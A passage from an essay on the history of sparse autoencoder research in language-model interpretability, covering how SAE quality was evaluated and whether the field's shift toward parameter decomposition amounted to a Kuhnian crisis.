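SAE researchers could always measure fidelity and L0, but they had no list of a language model's true features to check against. In a 2024 online discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Nanda wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". Bushnaq (2024), like Gao and colleagues, complained that the usual way of reporting fidelity made SAEs look better than they were. It treated equal rises in prediction loss as equally bad, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation.

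DeepMind's account of its 2024 work is the most direct evidence that the standard trade-off steered research. Social factors probably mattered too. The essay defending SAEs attributes much of their popularity to Nanda's charisma and his mentoring of many young researchers. Public code and ready-made SAEs must have made new variants easier to test, but this does not show why any particular researcher built one.

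### Was this a crisis?

Some of the record fits Kuhn's description. Researchers were debating fundamentals, and some inventors of SAE variants had begun working on a rival method, parameter decomposition. Dan Braun, who led the work on end-to-end SAEs, and Bart Bussmann, who led the work on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, both co-wrote the 2026 parameter decomposition paper.

But no rival had won general acceptance, and researchers kept publishing new variants, which suggests that many still found the old puzzles worth solving. The two laboratories mainly changed their goals. They no longer gave priority to explaining a network completely, but the probes and steering vectors they used still treated concepts as directions. This is closest to the second of Kuhn's three endings, in which researchers set a problem aside for later. Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAE research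 if someone made significant progress on its core problems.
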